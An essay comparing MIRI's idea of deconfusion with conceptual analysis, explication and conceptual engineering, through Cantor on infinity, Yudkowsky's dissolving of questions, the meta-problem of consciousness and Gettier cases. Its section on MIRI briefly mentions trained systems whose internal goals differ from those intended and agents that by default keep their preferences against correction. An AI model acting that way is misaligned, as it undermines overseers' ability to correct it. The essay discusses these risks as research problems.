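# Deconfusion in AI alignment compared with conceptual analysis, explication and conceptual engineering in philosophy

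## What deconfusion means and which philosophical methods resemble it

Deconfusion is research that aims to make it possible to think clearly about a topic. The term comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, defined deconfusion in a research update as, roughly, making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He warned that the full idea was hard to get across.

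Philosophers have worked on unclear concepts for much longer than alignment researchers have, using methods called conceptual analysis, explication and conceptual engineering. A philosopher may well wonder what Soares's definition of deconfusion adds to them. Soares's main example, from mathematics, is a good place to start because its history is well known and anyone can check the steps.

### Eight plus infinity

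At the age of ten, Soares recalled, he had puzzled over how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and over what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The trouble is easy to reproduce. Write

8 + ∞ = ∞

and take ∞ away from each side, as in ordinary algebra. The result is 8 = 0. Every step looks like something a careful pupil may do, so the pupil cannot tell which one to give up. The best mathematicians of 1700, in Soares's telling, were no better off. By twenty he was out of the difficulty, though he was no better a mathematician than they had been. He had learned concepts that later mathematicians worked out, above all Georg Cantor in the nineteenth century. The entry *Infinity* (2021) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise credits Cantor's theory of infinite numbers with probably having done the most to untangle the confusions around the subject.

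Cantor's repair begins by defining two collections as the same size when their members pair off one to one, with none left over on either side. We can use this test to show that a hand has as many fingers as a foot has toes without counting either. The test also works for infinite collections, such as the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. If we add eight new objects to the whole numbers, we can pair the enlarged collection with the original one by matching the new objects with 1 to 8, the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on, so that every member has a partner. This makes "eight plus infinity is infinity" a small theorem about ℵ₀ (aleph-null), Cantor's symbol for the size of the collection of whole numbers.

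The same definition shows why the subtraction fails. Removing all the whole numbers from the whole numbers leaves nothing, removing only those above 8 leaves eight numbers, and removing the even ones leaves infinitely many. In each case, a collection of size ℵ₀ is removed from another of size ℵ₀. "ℵ₀ minus ℵ₀" therefore has no single value, so the step that led to 8 = 0 is invalid.

The infinity that mathematicians use for limits behaves the same way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, 1/x² and 1/x⁴ both grow without bound as x approaches 0. Yet 1/x² minus itself stays at 0, 1/x² minus 1/x⁴ falls without bound, and 1/x² minus (2 + 1/x²) is always −2.

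Soares was impressed that this clarity can pass from one person to another. A twenty-year-old who could never have invented Cantor's theory can learn it and stop talking nonsense. He thought whole sciences had begun to advance quickly only once clarity could be passed on in this way. Michael Faraday recorded his understanding of electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell turned it into a few lines of mathematics that others could use.

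The history is more complicated than this use of it suggests. In 1638 Galileo observed that the square numbers (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) seem fewer than the whole numbers, which include them and many others. But each square can be paired with its root, so the two collections also seem equal. Matthew Parker's *Philosophical Method and Galileo's Paradox of Infinity* describes three responses to this puzzle. Galileo concluded that "equal", "greater" and "less" do not apply to infinite collections. In the nineteenth century, Bernard Bolzano kept the principle that a whole is greater than its part and denied that pairing proves equality. Cantor accepted pairing as the test of equality and gave up the part-whole principle.

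Cantor also noticed that the concept of number splits in two for infinite collections. A cardinal number gives the size of a collection, and an ordinal number gives the arrangement of a collection whose members have a certain kind of order. The difference hardly matters for finite collections, but for infinite ones it changes the answer to the child's question. Cantor's name for the arrangement 1, 2, 3, … is ω. If eight objects are added before the sequence, the arrangement is still ω. If they are added after the whole sequence, the arrangement is a new one, ω + 8, because it has a last member.

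In *Measuring the Size of Infinite Collections of Natural Numbers*, Paolo Mancosu questions whether Cantor's choice was forced, since the conviction that a part is smaller than the whole also has a long history. In the early 2000s, Vieri Benci, Mauro Di Nasso and Marco Forti developed a theory of "numerosities" that preserves this principle. Under their theory, there are fewer squares than whole numbers, and the whole numbers with eight extra objects outnumber the whole numbers alone. A child who learned numerosities would therefore reject 8 + ∞ = ∞ before reaching the subtraction.

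Parker concludes that questions about infinite size had no settled answer until somebody refined the concept, and that Cantor's refinement was justified by its usefulness and elegance. Soares, by contrast, wrote of finding concepts that "cleave nature at its joints", which suggests that the right ones are there to be discovered. Parker seems to have the better case for infinity, since a rival concept also works. Much of the disagreement between the methods depends on whether the same is true of the concepts that alignment researchers care about, which the case of infinity doesn't settle.

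### Why MIRI wanted this kind of work

Soares traced MIRI's interest in deconfusion to the power of future AI. He argued that if people build AI smarter than they are, it will exert enormous forces of optimization on the world, and that people must aim larger forces more precisely. He suspected that the existing concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" were not clear enough to allow that precision, even for researchers who cared a great deal about safety. Part of his evidence was that, if pressed to explain either word, he would have to be careful to avoid talking nonsense.

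That is weak evidence by itself, but Soares also worked through an example. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, programs that play chess and Go, reason only about a board. Intuitively, this is one reason why nobody needs to fear that they will take over the world, however much computing power they get. Some alignment difficulties seem to arise only when a system is "reasoning about the real world", but it is hard to say what that phrase means. It cannot mean that the possibilities the system considers include reality as it is, because ancient humans reasoned perfectly well without knowing that physical equations describe the universe. It might mean that the system builds small models of the whole of reality, but then we would need to explain why a hunter-gatherer's thoughts about a forest full of spirits count as such a model and a chessboard does not. Soares had no answer, and he suspected that the questions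 were confused.

He also did not expect building AI to produce the missing concepts as a by-product. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding guiding the process, and humans pursue goals that only loosely match spreading their genes, as their taste for ice cream and use of birth control show. Engineers who train systems through many small automatic adjustments might likewise end up with a capable system whose internal goals differ from the ones they trained it for.

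Soares wanted MIRI's research to give future developers "an unobstructed view of the problem", and did not expect its results to tell anyone directly how to build a safe system. He pointed to a comparison by his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagined people trying to land on the Moon before they had calculus or Newtonian mechanics. Their first problem would be that they had no way to state what the difficulty was.

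In a comment on Rob Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a LessWrong post linking to the update, John Maxwell offered a simpler explanation of one confusion. He remarked that machine learning researchers almost always use "optimization" for finding the highest or lowest value of a function. MIRI used the word for that and also for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences, and Maxwell thought the two activities had little in common. If he was right, using a different word for each would clear up part of the confusion. But it would not explain when optimizing a function during training might yield a system that pursues goals of its own, which was Soares's worry.

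Soares claimed "some history of success" for MIRI at this kind of research, adding "according to me, at least". Much of it belongs to agent foundations, the basic theory of reasoning, deciding and goal-seeking systems. His list, with brief glosses, runs as follows:

- the present understanding that accidents with advanced AI are an important risk;
- the understanding that an aligned AI is possible at least in theory, partly because a system that acts on preferences about outcomes will by default want to keep those preferences;
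- early statements of particular problems, among them corrigibility (getting a system to accept correction), the Löbian obstacle (a reasoner's difficulty in trusting proofs by a reasoner like itself) and subsystem alignment (stopping a system's parts from working against each other);
- timeless decision theory and its successors, updateless and functional decision theory, which are accounts of rational choice;
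- logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements;
- reflective oracles, a mathematical device for agents that reason about agents like themselves;
- smaller results, such as conditions under which programs cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and progress on how a system can reason about a smarter successor.

These examples differ in kind. A theorem about cooperating programs has a proof, whereas the belief that AI accidents matter is a judgment that people can dispute. Soares also called "confused" several things people said about AI risk in 1998, including the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see what is good and so do it. That claim may be false, but it is a philosophical position with a long history, and calling it nonsense requires more argument than calling "8 = 0" nonsense.

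### Words, concepts and cases

Comparing deconfusion with the philosophers' methods requires distinguishing words from concepts. If Maxwell is right, "optimization" is one word for two concepts. Two words can also express one concept. Cantor spoke of the "power" of a collection for about a decade before he called the same thing its cardinal number in print. People can therefore agree in their words and differ in their concepts, or the reverse. Parker adds the question of whose concept is meant. "The concept of number" might mean the conditions that everyone in a community associates with the word, those that one person associates with it, or something more objective that nobody has fully grasped.

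In philosophy, a concept's extension is the set of things it applies to. The extension of "even number" is 2, 4, 6 and so on. Two concepts may apply to the same things in every familiar case but differ in unfamiliar ones. For example, "pairs off with" and "is neither larger nor smaller than" agree for finite collections, but mathematicians found that they differ for infinite ones.

A condition is necessary for a concept if everything that falls under the concept meets it, and sufficient if everything that meets it falls under the concept. Being divisible by two is both necessary and sufficient for a whole number to be even. Cantor held that being able to pair off the members of two collections is necessary and sufficient for the collections to have the same size; Bolzano denied that it was sufficient. Many everyday concepts may have no tidy set of such conditions. Parker borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's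 comparison of a concept to a rope held together by many overlapping fibres, none of which runs its whole length. *Conceptual Engineering*, an essay on LessWrong, goes further and treats the search for such conditions as a mistake about what concepts are.

A case judgment, which philosophers often call an intuition, is a considered verdict on whether a concept applies to a described case. An example is "There are fewer squares than whole numbers", which contradicts Cantor's definition.

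Conceptual analysis specifies what falls under an existing concept and tests that account against judgments about particular cases. Explication, as the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described it, replaces a vague concept with a more exact one that can be used in its place for a given purpose. Conceptual engineering, as David Chalmers defines it in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, is the design, implementation and evaluation of concepts, whether the result keeps an old word or gets a new one. Yudkowsky's earlier approach was to explain why a question seems to need an answer.

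Real episodes can be hard to classify under these headings. The logician Kurt Gödel thought Cantor had captured the concept of number that people already loosely grasped, which would make the achievement conceptual analysis. He appealed to a case in which the members of two collections pair off. If we imagine altering the members of one collection until they are indistinguishable from their partners, he argued, the two collections surely have the same number. Parker finds this compelling but replies that the part-whole principle is compelling too. Although neither he nor Gödel disputes the mathematics, Parker describes the episode as refining or engineering concepts to suit a purpose.

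Four questions help to compare the methods: what starts the inquiry, what counts as data, what the inquiry produces, and what counts as success. Soares's update contains at least partial answers for deconfusion. An inquiry starts when someone notices that they cannot explain a word, or state a problem, without talking nonsense. The data are less clear. Soares mentioned researchers' intuitions and said that MIRI had begun to build software to test them, but he gave no rule for what to do when intuitions conflict, as they did over the squares. The product is an understanding that other people can acquire, and a published theorem matters mainly as evidence that somebody has reached it.

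Deconfusion succeeds when people can think coherently about the topic, which Soares admitted was difficult to show. He wrote that, for the time being, one had to recognize success mostly through abstract arguments, with little support from concrete demonstrations. He also complained that AI had no venue for papers about having become a little less confused about something, partly because the new insight tends to sound obvious once stated.

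## Dissolving a question by explaining why it seems to need an answer

Ten years before Soares's update, Eliezer Yudkowsky described how to dissolve a question instead of answering it. Dissolving a question, in his sense, means explaining the mental process that makes it seem to need an answer, until no question remains. Cantor, by contrast, kept the question of what eight plus infinity is and gave people a concept they could use to answer it.

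Yudkowsky set out the procedure in *Dissolving the Question* (2008), with free will as the main case. He wrote that most people who consider the question collect arguments on each side and then pick one. More careful people define "free will" and ask again. Others argue that the notion is self-contradictory, or that no observation could bear on it, so the question is meaningless. Yudkowsky thought this last group could be right and still have stopped too early. People's belief that they have free will is a fact about human psychology, and proving the belief false or meaningless does not explain why they hold it. Someone who has followed the proof may feel as puzzled as before.

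His alternative comes to four steps:

1. Decline to answer the question, and decline to argue that it has no answer.
2. Ask what kind of mental process would lead people to raise the question and argue about it.
3. Describe that process in parts that are not themselves confusing, in enough detail for a reader to walk through it.
4. Check whether any sense of an open question remains. If it does, go back to the third step.

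The third step is the hard one, and Yudkowsky gave an example of how to fail at it. Someone might propose that hunter-gatherers who believed in free will had a more positive outlook and so left more children. Even if true, this would explain only why evolution might favour the belief, not how a brain produces it. Yudkowsky wanted something closer to a flowchart of the mistake, and he thought people who had refuted a belief but could not draw the flowchart should admit they had more to do. *How An Algorithm Feels*, a later wiki entry by Yudkowsky and Nesov, adds that the answer "An algorithm does it!" is no better than an appeal to magic.

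Yudkowsky took the second step from psychology. Researchers who study biases in human judgment often learn more about mental processes from people's errors than from their correct answers, and he treated philosophical confusions the same way. Conceptual analysts treat the judgment that a falling tree makes a sound as evidence about what counts as a sound, while Yudkowsky treats it as evidence about the person who makes the judgment.

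### The falling tree

The worked example comes from *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* (2008), an essay published a month earlier. Two people argue about whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in an empty forest. One says that it makes a sound like any other falling tree, and the other asks how there can be a sound that no one hears. The usual diagnosis is that "sound" can mean either vibrations in the air or the experience of hearing. If asked, both people would agree that there are vibrations and that no one has an experience of hearing. Yudkowsky accepted this diagnosis and wanted to know why people keep arguing anyway.

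Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a factory where a worker sorts blue, egg-shaped objects, or "bleggs", from red cubes, or "rubes". Bleggs are furred, glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Rubes are smooth and dark and contain palladium. But about 2% of the blue eggs contain palladium too. Is one of these a blegg? If the worker wants to know which bin to put it in, she should treat it as a rube, because the bins are for the metals. If she wants to know whether it will glow when she turns off the light, she should treat it as a blegg, because these odd objects glow as often as other blue eggs do. In each case "Is it a blegg?" stands in for another question that has an answer. If she already knows the object's colour, shape, texture, glow and metal, she has nothing left to predict, yet she may still wonder whether it is really a blegg.

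Yudkowsky compared two simple neural networks that could do the worker's job. The first has one unit for each property and a link between every pair of units, so seeing blue directly raises the expectation of an egg shape, fur and the other blegg properties. The second adds a central unit for the category, and each property links only to that unit. Seeing blue makes the central unit more active, which in turn raises the expectation of the other blegg properties. For n properties, the first network needs n(n − 1)/2 links and the second needs n. Five properties therefore require 10 links in the first and 5 in the second, and twenty require 190 and 20. The first network may also oscillate without settling. Yudkowsky thought the second, which is faster and uses fewer links, was much more likely to resemble a human brain.

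Once the worker knows all five properties, every unit in the first network has an observed value. The second network also has a central unit, whose value she cannot observe. Yudkowsky proposed that, to a mind built like the second network, this unit feels like a question still to be answered. In daily life vibrations and hearing nearly always go together, so one category serves for both, but in the empty forest there are vibrations and no hearing. He described the dispute about Pluto in the same way. People who know its orbit, shape and mass still ask whether it is a planet, whereas a mind built like the first network would have nothing further to ask. He thought even the reply "it depends how you define 'planet'" was part of the dispute, because it concerns how to wire up the central unit.

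Suppose each property adds 1 to the central unit if it is typical of bleggs and subtracts 1 if it is typical of rubes. A blue, egg-shaped, furred, glowing object with palladium inside scores 4 − 1 = 3, so it counts as a blegg. A mining engineer who gives the metal a weight of 5 gets 4 − 5 = −1, so it counts as a rube. The worker and the engineer classify the object differently even though they agree on all five properties and neither has missed a sixth.

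But the arithmetic also shows a gap in the explanation. If the weights stay constant, the five inputs determine the central unit's value, and each of the two people should feel sure of the answer. Yudkowsky wrote that the unit's activation "can still vary" when everything around it is known, but did not say why. Perhaps the score is sometimes close to zero, or the weights change as people think of different purposes.

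He also acknowledged that the networks were a metaphor and that real brains are far more complicated. His case for the second design rests on its economy, and he reported no experiment on whether a leftover category produces the feeling of a leftover question. He therefore showed how a mind could come to argue about the tree, but that human minds do it this way remains a plausible psychological hypothesis.

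### Free will as a planner's view of its options

Yudkowsky asked his readers, as homework, to trace the mental processes behind the intuitions that drive the free will debate, without arguing about whether people have free will, whether it is compatible with determinism, or whether the question makes sense. In June 2008 he published his own answer, which centers on the word "could", in several essays, including *Possibility and Could-ness*.

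A walker at a fork in the road decides which way to go by imagining where each path leads, comparing the results and picking the better one. She has to treat both paths as possible before she compares them, because a planner that first ruled out every path it was not going to take would have nothing to compare. If she goes right, she can truthfully say afterwards that she could have gone left. On Yudkowsky's account, this means that she considered going left as an option and would have gone left if she had preferred it. The statement can be true even if the laws of physics determined the outcome.

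The puzzle arises when somebody compares this "could" with another. Suppose that the laws of physics and the state of the world that morning settle which path the walker will take. Then, in one sense, only the right-hand path could happen. She finds two possible futures when she plans, but a physicist's description includes only one. If she takes both to describe the same kind of possibility, they contradict each other, much as the two people in the forest seem to. It may also seem that physics settles the choice without her. In *Thou Art Physics*, another essay from that June, Yudkowsky replied that her deliberation is itself part of the physics. The past settles what she does through her weighing of the paths.

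The account of planning explains why an action-chooser should feel free, because it gives a reason why any planner would need to treat several actions as open. Nobody could work out that reason from the slogan alone that later spread on LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded. *How some algorithms feel from inside*, a post that collects applications of the slogan, has the entry "Free will is how an action-chooser feels from inside", along with similar lines about self-esteem and happiness.

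Yudkowsky's analysis of "could" had a precedent. In 1912 the philosopher G. E. Moore suggested that "he could have done otherwise" may mean that he would have done otherwise if he had so chosen. Yudkowsky added an explanation of why a mind would come to use such a notion. Neither of them resolves the worry about blame that brings many people to the subject. Does a thief deserve punishment if the state of the world before his birth made the theft certain? Even if honesty was among the options he considered, somebody who doubts that he deserves punishment will ask whether having an option in that sense is enough, and the account of planning does not settle this. Yudkowsky could also look for the mental process behind ideas of desert, but a court would still have to decide what to do with the thief.

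### How much of this philosophers had already done

The diagnosis of the falling tree is older than Yudkowsky's essay. A century before, William James told a story about campers who argued over whether a man walking round a tree also went round a squirrel that kept moving to the far side of the trunk. James answered that it depended on what they meant in practice by "going round". Reason, a writer from outside academic philosophy who had offered bounties for clear precedents, notes in *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language* (2021) that Yudkowsky openly cites James, Charles Peirce and Alfred Korzybski. The paper also finds a case where Yudkowsky may have influenced academic philosophy. Yudkowsky advised people in a dispute to "taboo" the disputed word and carry on without it, and Chalmers proposed nearly the same test some years later in *Verbal Disputes* (2011).

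Rudolf Carnap took the step that Yudkowsky thought correct but insufficient. In *Pseudoproblems in Philosophy* (1928), Carnap imagined two geographers, one who believes in a world outside the mind and one who does not, sent to find out whether a certain mountain in Africa exists. They would agree about the mountain's existence, position and height. Carnap concluded that their remaining disagreement had no factual content. He did not ask what in the geographers' minds made it seem factual.

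In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that the clarity he was after would make philosophical problems disappear completely, which is close to Yudkowsky's fourth step. But he thought philosophers should get there by describing how people use words, without offering explanations, whereas Yudkowsky's third step is to give a causal explanation.

W. V. Quine welcomed causal explanations, proposing that philosophers who ask how people get from sensory stimulation to a picture of the world should "settle for psychology". But he was studying how people get from evidence to theory, and he did not explain what produces particular philosophical puzzles. Daniel Dennett is closer to Yudkowsky. He recommended that researchers studying consciousness record what people say about their experience, treat it as an account of how things seem to them, and leave open which parts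 are true until somebody has explained why they say it.

Luke Muehlhauser, later MIRI's executive director, argued in *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy* (2011) that Less Wrong's standard positions had been standard for half a century within a movement called Quinean naturalism. Quinean naturalists treat philosophy as continuous with science, reject the kind of free will that would need a break in the causal order, and prefer dissolving or reframing old questions to answering them directly. The post also criticised philosophers' reliance on intuition.

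Yudkowsky disagreed in the comments. He allowed that philosophers could be useful but said that LessWrong was not a branch of mainstream philosophy. He had worked out his positions when his thinking about AI needed them, then looked up the nearest philosophical equivalents, which were never quite right for his purpose. As a test of the difference, he expected a standard naturalist to say that free will is nonsense, whereas he would describe the algorithms that give rise to the intuitions about it. He knew of only one other writer who worked that way, Gary Drescher, although he had heard rumours that the idea was in books by Dennett that he had not read.

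Muehlhauser's last reply is itself a small example of dissolving a question. He wrote that the two bodies of work share many assumptions and that both turn philosophical debates into questions about cognition. He was also happy to believe that Yudkowsky had developed most of his ideas independently. Given all that, he saw no further question about whether LessWrong was "really" part of the movement. This seems right, because calling LessWrong a "branch" of the movement could mean either that it descended from the movement or that it resembles it, and the two men hardly disagreed about either.

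Another commenter, djc, who wrote on the site as a professional philosopher, thought Quine was the wrong precursor and called the approach "logical empiricism with a computational twist". Logical empiricists such as Carnap tied the meaning of a statement to the observations that would confirm it. The label fits the first half of the method, where Yudkowsky points out that nothing anyone expects to observe depends on whether the tree "makes a sound". It fits his wider views less well, since he said in the same thread that a photon which has passed beyond the reach of any possible observation either goes on existing or does not, and that the difference is meaningful. Reason also objects to the label, because Yudkowsky argued at length against the logical positivists' view of words and definitions. djc thought professional philosophers could learn from LessWrong's ideas about friendly AI and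 decision theory, but did not mention dissolving questions.

Reason also interviewed Jon Livengood, a philosopher at Urbana-Champaign, in 2020. Livengood was sympathetic to LessWrong and knew both sides, having read and commented on the site as a graduate student in Pittsburgh. He recalled that most of the discussion at the time seemed indistinguishable from high-level amateur or low-level professional philosophy. He compared the participants to bright graduate students who had decent ideas but lacked the professional vocabulary. He granted that the site had a house style, but thought its claims were close enough to the mainstream for academics to recognise them as philosophy. He placed it near philosophy departments that favour science and mathematics, including Carnegie Mellon's and the one where he trained, and thought Carnap would belong in that group if he were alive.

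Livengood thought the idea that a real disagreement should make some observable difference was great and mostly right, but he doubted that anyone could turn it into an exact theory of meaning. He also had a reservation about Korzybski's comparison of beliefs to a map and the world to a territory, which Yudkowsky often uses, because people's beliefs sometimes help create the thing they describe. Whether a coin is money, for example, depends on how people treat it, and if shopkeepers stop counting it as money, that matters to anyone who holds one. The factory example is different, because the worker's calling an object a blegg changes nothing about it.

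### When explaining a belief counts against it

Explaining why people believe something does not by itself show that the belief is false. Vision scientists can describe how light from a cup reaches the eye and how the brain forms the belief that a cup is there, and nobody concludes that there is no cup. In a mirage, warm air above a road bends light from the sky, and a driver takes that light for water. This explanation does count against the belief, because it accounts for what the driver sees without any water, whereas the explanation of seeing a cup includes the cup.

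The leftover unit in Yudkowsky's second network looks more like the mirage. It would give people the sense of a further fact about the tree whether or not there was one. But Yudkowsky took the usual diagnosis as a premise. He had concluded that there was no further fact before he drew any network, and he used the networks to explain why people think there is one. Free will and consciousness have no agreed diagnosis to start from, so explaining why those questions seem to need an answer has to supply more of the argument for dissolving them.

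The test of the mirage isn't decisive either. A psychologist may be able to explain why people believe that 2 + 2 = 4 by describing how they learn to count apples and fingers, without mentioning numbers as things in their own right. Few of us would give up arithmetic because of this explanation. Philosophers disagree about why we needn't, but any rule that discredits a belief whenever the explanation for it leaves out what the belief is about would discredit a great many beliefs.

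The method has a further limit for alignment research. Soares judged that AlphaGo does not reason about the real world, but he could not say what he meant. If researchers found out exactly what goes on in their own heads when they make that judgment, they would learn which features of the program prompt it, and some of the confusion might clear up. But to find out whether those features keep a system safe, they would still have to study the system.

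A commenter on Muehlhauser's post raised a different difficulty. Yudkowsky had written that a person looking at a green cup is really seeing a picture reconstructed in the visual cortex. The commenter replied that the person sees a cup, which is ceramic, has weight and stands on the table. If she saw a picture in her brain, something else in there would have to look at it, an idea Dennett had mocked as the "Cartesian Theatre". Yudkowsky can drop the picture with little loss, since he needs only the claim that processes in the brain affect how things look. But in writing of "how an algorithm feels from inside", he also assumes that there is something it feels like to run one. This assumption matters when the subject is feeling, though it is harmless when the subject is trees or planets.

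### Consciousness and the meta-problem

The hard problem of consciousness, as David Chalmers calls it, is to explain why the brain's processing comes with any experience at all. Someone could explain how a person tells red from green, reports the difference and acts on it, and still wonder why seeing red feels like something. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), Chalmers turned to explaining why people think there is a hard problem. This is the same task as Yudkowsky's second step, and Chalmers thought it worth a large research programme even though he believes the hard problem is real.

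Chalmers avoided the trouble with "feels" by framing the meta-problem in terms of what people say and judge, such as "no physical account could capture what pain is like". Saying and judging are behaviour in a broad sense, so scientists should be able to explain them by the usual means. He asked for an explanation that does not mention consciousness, so that it would not assume the answer. In one type of candidate explanation, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own states. The model represents the states for red and green as different but contains nothing about the processing behind the difference. A person who relies on the model will therefore find the two different in a way she cannot break down further, and will say that no description of the processing captures the difference.

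If an explanation of this kind is correct, a critic can argue as before that people would believe in the hard problem whether or not there was anything behind it, so the belief is not justified. Chalmers took this argument seriously and gave several reasons why a problem may remain. An explanation that leaves consciousness out may be incomplete, because consciousness could be what carries out the processes it describes, as the cup is what reflects the light. Or a person's grounds for believing that she is in pain may not depend on what caused the belief, because she is directly aware of the pain. He also thought it obvious that people feel pain, and rejected any theory on which they don't.

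Yudkowsky's own view was close to the first of these replies. In *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008) he attacked the view that consciousness has no effect on what people say, a view Chalmers had defended as a possibility. He argued that whatever makes people talk about their inner experience is a good candidate for being that experience. He expected an explanation of this talk to show what consciousness is, not that it doesn't exist.

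Illusionists, such as Dennett and Keith Frankish, go further. They hold that experiences only seem to have the private, indescribable qualities that give rise to the hard problem. They accept that people are in pain, if that means being in a state that makes them wince, want it to stop and judge it to be awful, but they deny that there is an extra felt quality. Chalmers objects that this quality is evident. They reply that a brain with the simplified self-model would find it evident, and insist on it as firmly as he does, even if it did not exist. On their view, the seeming consists in such judgments and dispositions, so it does not require a felt quality.

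Chalmers accepts that a being with the same mechanism but no consciousness would make the same arguments, word for word. He replies that his evidence is the pain itself, not anything he says about it. So even if both sides accepted a complete solution to the meta-problem, an illusionist could conclude that there is nothing left to explain, while Chalmers could still consider the hard problem unsolved.

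## Conceptual analysis, or testing definitions against cases

Conceptual analysts take a question such as "What is knowledge?" at face value and try to answer it. They propose a definition, look for a case it doesn't fit, and revise it. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is telling the truth and returning what one owes. Socrates asks whether it would be just to return weapons to a friend who has gone mad. Muehlhauser used this exchange in *Concepts Don't Work That Way* (2011) to introduce the method, which he then attacked.

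### Knowledge and the ten coins

For a long time many philosophers accepted roughly this definition. A person knows a statement when:

1. the statement is true;
2. the person believes it;
3. the person is justified in believing it.

The third condition excludes lucky guesses. In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that a belief can meet all three conditions and still be true by luck. Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, retell one of his cases. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president tells Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and he had good reasons for it, but Gettier judged that he did not know it.

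One repair is to add a fourth condition, that the belief must not rest on a false premise. Smith then no longer counts as knowing, because he relied on "Jones will get the job". In another case, a driver passes through a region that has three fake barn fronts for every real barn. She looks at a real barn and thinks "That's a barn". She doesn't seem to have reasoned from anything false, yet many philosophers deny that she knows it is a barn.

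Robert Nozick proposed that a person knows a statement only if she would not have believed it had it been false. The driver fails this condition, because if there had been no barn at that spot, there might well have been a barn front, and it would have fooled her. Saul Kripke replied with a case in which the barn is red and the inhabitants cannot paint their fakes red. The driver now meets Nozick's condition for "That's a red barn" but still fails it for "That's a barn". On Nozick's account, she would know that it is a red barn without knowing that it is a barn, which most philosophers found absurd.

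Linda Zagzebski explained in 1994 why attempts to repair the definition of knowledge keep failing. As long as a justified belief can be false, a critic can start with one that is false through bad luck, then change the story so that a second accident makes it true. The result is a new counterexample. Philosophers did learn from this literature that being right by accident is hard to reconcile with knowing, so Brian Weatherson was a little unfair to call it a merry-go-round. But they still have no definition that most of them accept.

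### The paradox of analysis

Even a successful definition would raise a puzzle, which C. H. Langford stated in 1942 while discussing G. E. Moore's work. An analysis appears to be either trivial or false. Take the statement that a brother is a male sibling. If "brother" and "male sibling" mean the same thing, the statement seems no more informative than "a brother is a brother", and if they differ in meaning, it is wrong.

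Laskowski and Finlay, in *Conceptual Analysis in Metaethics*, list eight tenets of what they call the classical theory of concepts. Two of these cause much of the trouble: that having a concept consists in grasping its definition, and that people can discover the contents of their concepts by reflection alone. Moore relied on assumptions like these in his "open question" argument about goodness. He argued that if "good" meant "pleasant", anyone who understood the words would find it self-evident that whatever is pleasant is good. People can sensibly doubt this, and Moore thought they could doubt every other proposed definition too, so he concluded that goodness has no definition. But his test looks too strict, because it would also reject a correct definition that took philosophers decades to find.

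The usual answer is that people can apply a concept without being able to state the rule they follow. English speakers say "a big red ball" and find "a red big ball" wrong, but few could explain why. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post recalled drawing circles for years before learning that a circle is the set of points at equal distance from a centre. That definition is both correct and informative. On this view, case judgments are useful because they reveal a rule that the speaker cannot report. But whether people have such a rule, and whether they all have the same one, are then questions for psychology.

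### Letting science find what fills the role

David Lewis and Frank Jackson developed a version of analysis that does not ask for a short definition in simpler terms. Lewis applied it to pain in the following way:

1. Collect the platitudes about pain, such as that injury usually causes it, and that it makes people wince and want it to stop.
2. Replace "pain" throughout with a blank: injury usually causes ___, and ___ makes people wince.
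3. Define pain as whatever fills the blank.
4. Ask scientists what does.

If neuroscientists find that a certain brain state plays the role that defines pain, it follows that pain is that brain state. The premise that defines pain by its role comes from conceptual analysis, and the premise that the brain state plays that role comes from neuroscience. Jackson treated water the same way. He analysed it as whatever fills the lakes and falls as rain, which chemists found to be H₂O.

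The platitudes need not all be true. People once thought that whales were fish, but when biologists found that they were not, they did not conclude that there were no whales. Jackson asked only for something that fits the platitudes nearly enough. The search can still fail, as it did for witches, or turn up more than one thing, as it did for "jade", which covers two different minerals.

To apply the method to Soares's puzzle about "reasoning about the real world", researchers would list what they take to be true of such reasoning, including that hunter-gatherers do it and AlphaGo does not, and then study the systems to find a property that fits the list. The result would depend heavily on the list. Jackson also wanted to define moral rightness by the platitudes of ordinary moral talk, and Muehlhauser objected that people disagree about those platitudes and about which of them matter most.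 Jackson knew he was making claims about how other people classify things. When asked why he did not poll people on their responses to cases, he said he favoured polls where they were necessary.

### What psychologists found about categories

In 2011, Muehlhauser objected that analysts were looking for something human brains do not contain. He drew on experiments about everyday categories, many of them by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch in the 1970s. In a 1978 study, Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people questions such as "Is an olive a fruit?" and asked them again later. People changed their answers 22% of the time for borderline items but less than 3% of the time for clear members and clear non-members, so carelessness cannot explain the difference.

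Rosch asked people to rate how typical various items were of ten categories, in the sense that trout are typical fish and eels are not. Their ratings agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.97 where 1 is complete agreement. Other experiments showed that typicality affects how people think. People are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is, and they more readily expect a disease to spread to other birds if they hear that robins have it than if they hear that eagles do. A list of necessary and sufficient conditions treats all members alike, so Muehlhauser concluded that the brain does not store concepts as such lists. *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis 1999) reports that Stephen Stich had already used this work against philosophers in 1993.

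The typicality results are weaker evidence than Muehlhauser suggested. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate some odd numbers, such as 3, as better examples than others. The same people agreed that a number is either odd or it isn't. A category can therefore have both typical members and a strict definition. The olive results are harder to dismiss, because people seem to have no settled boundary in that case.

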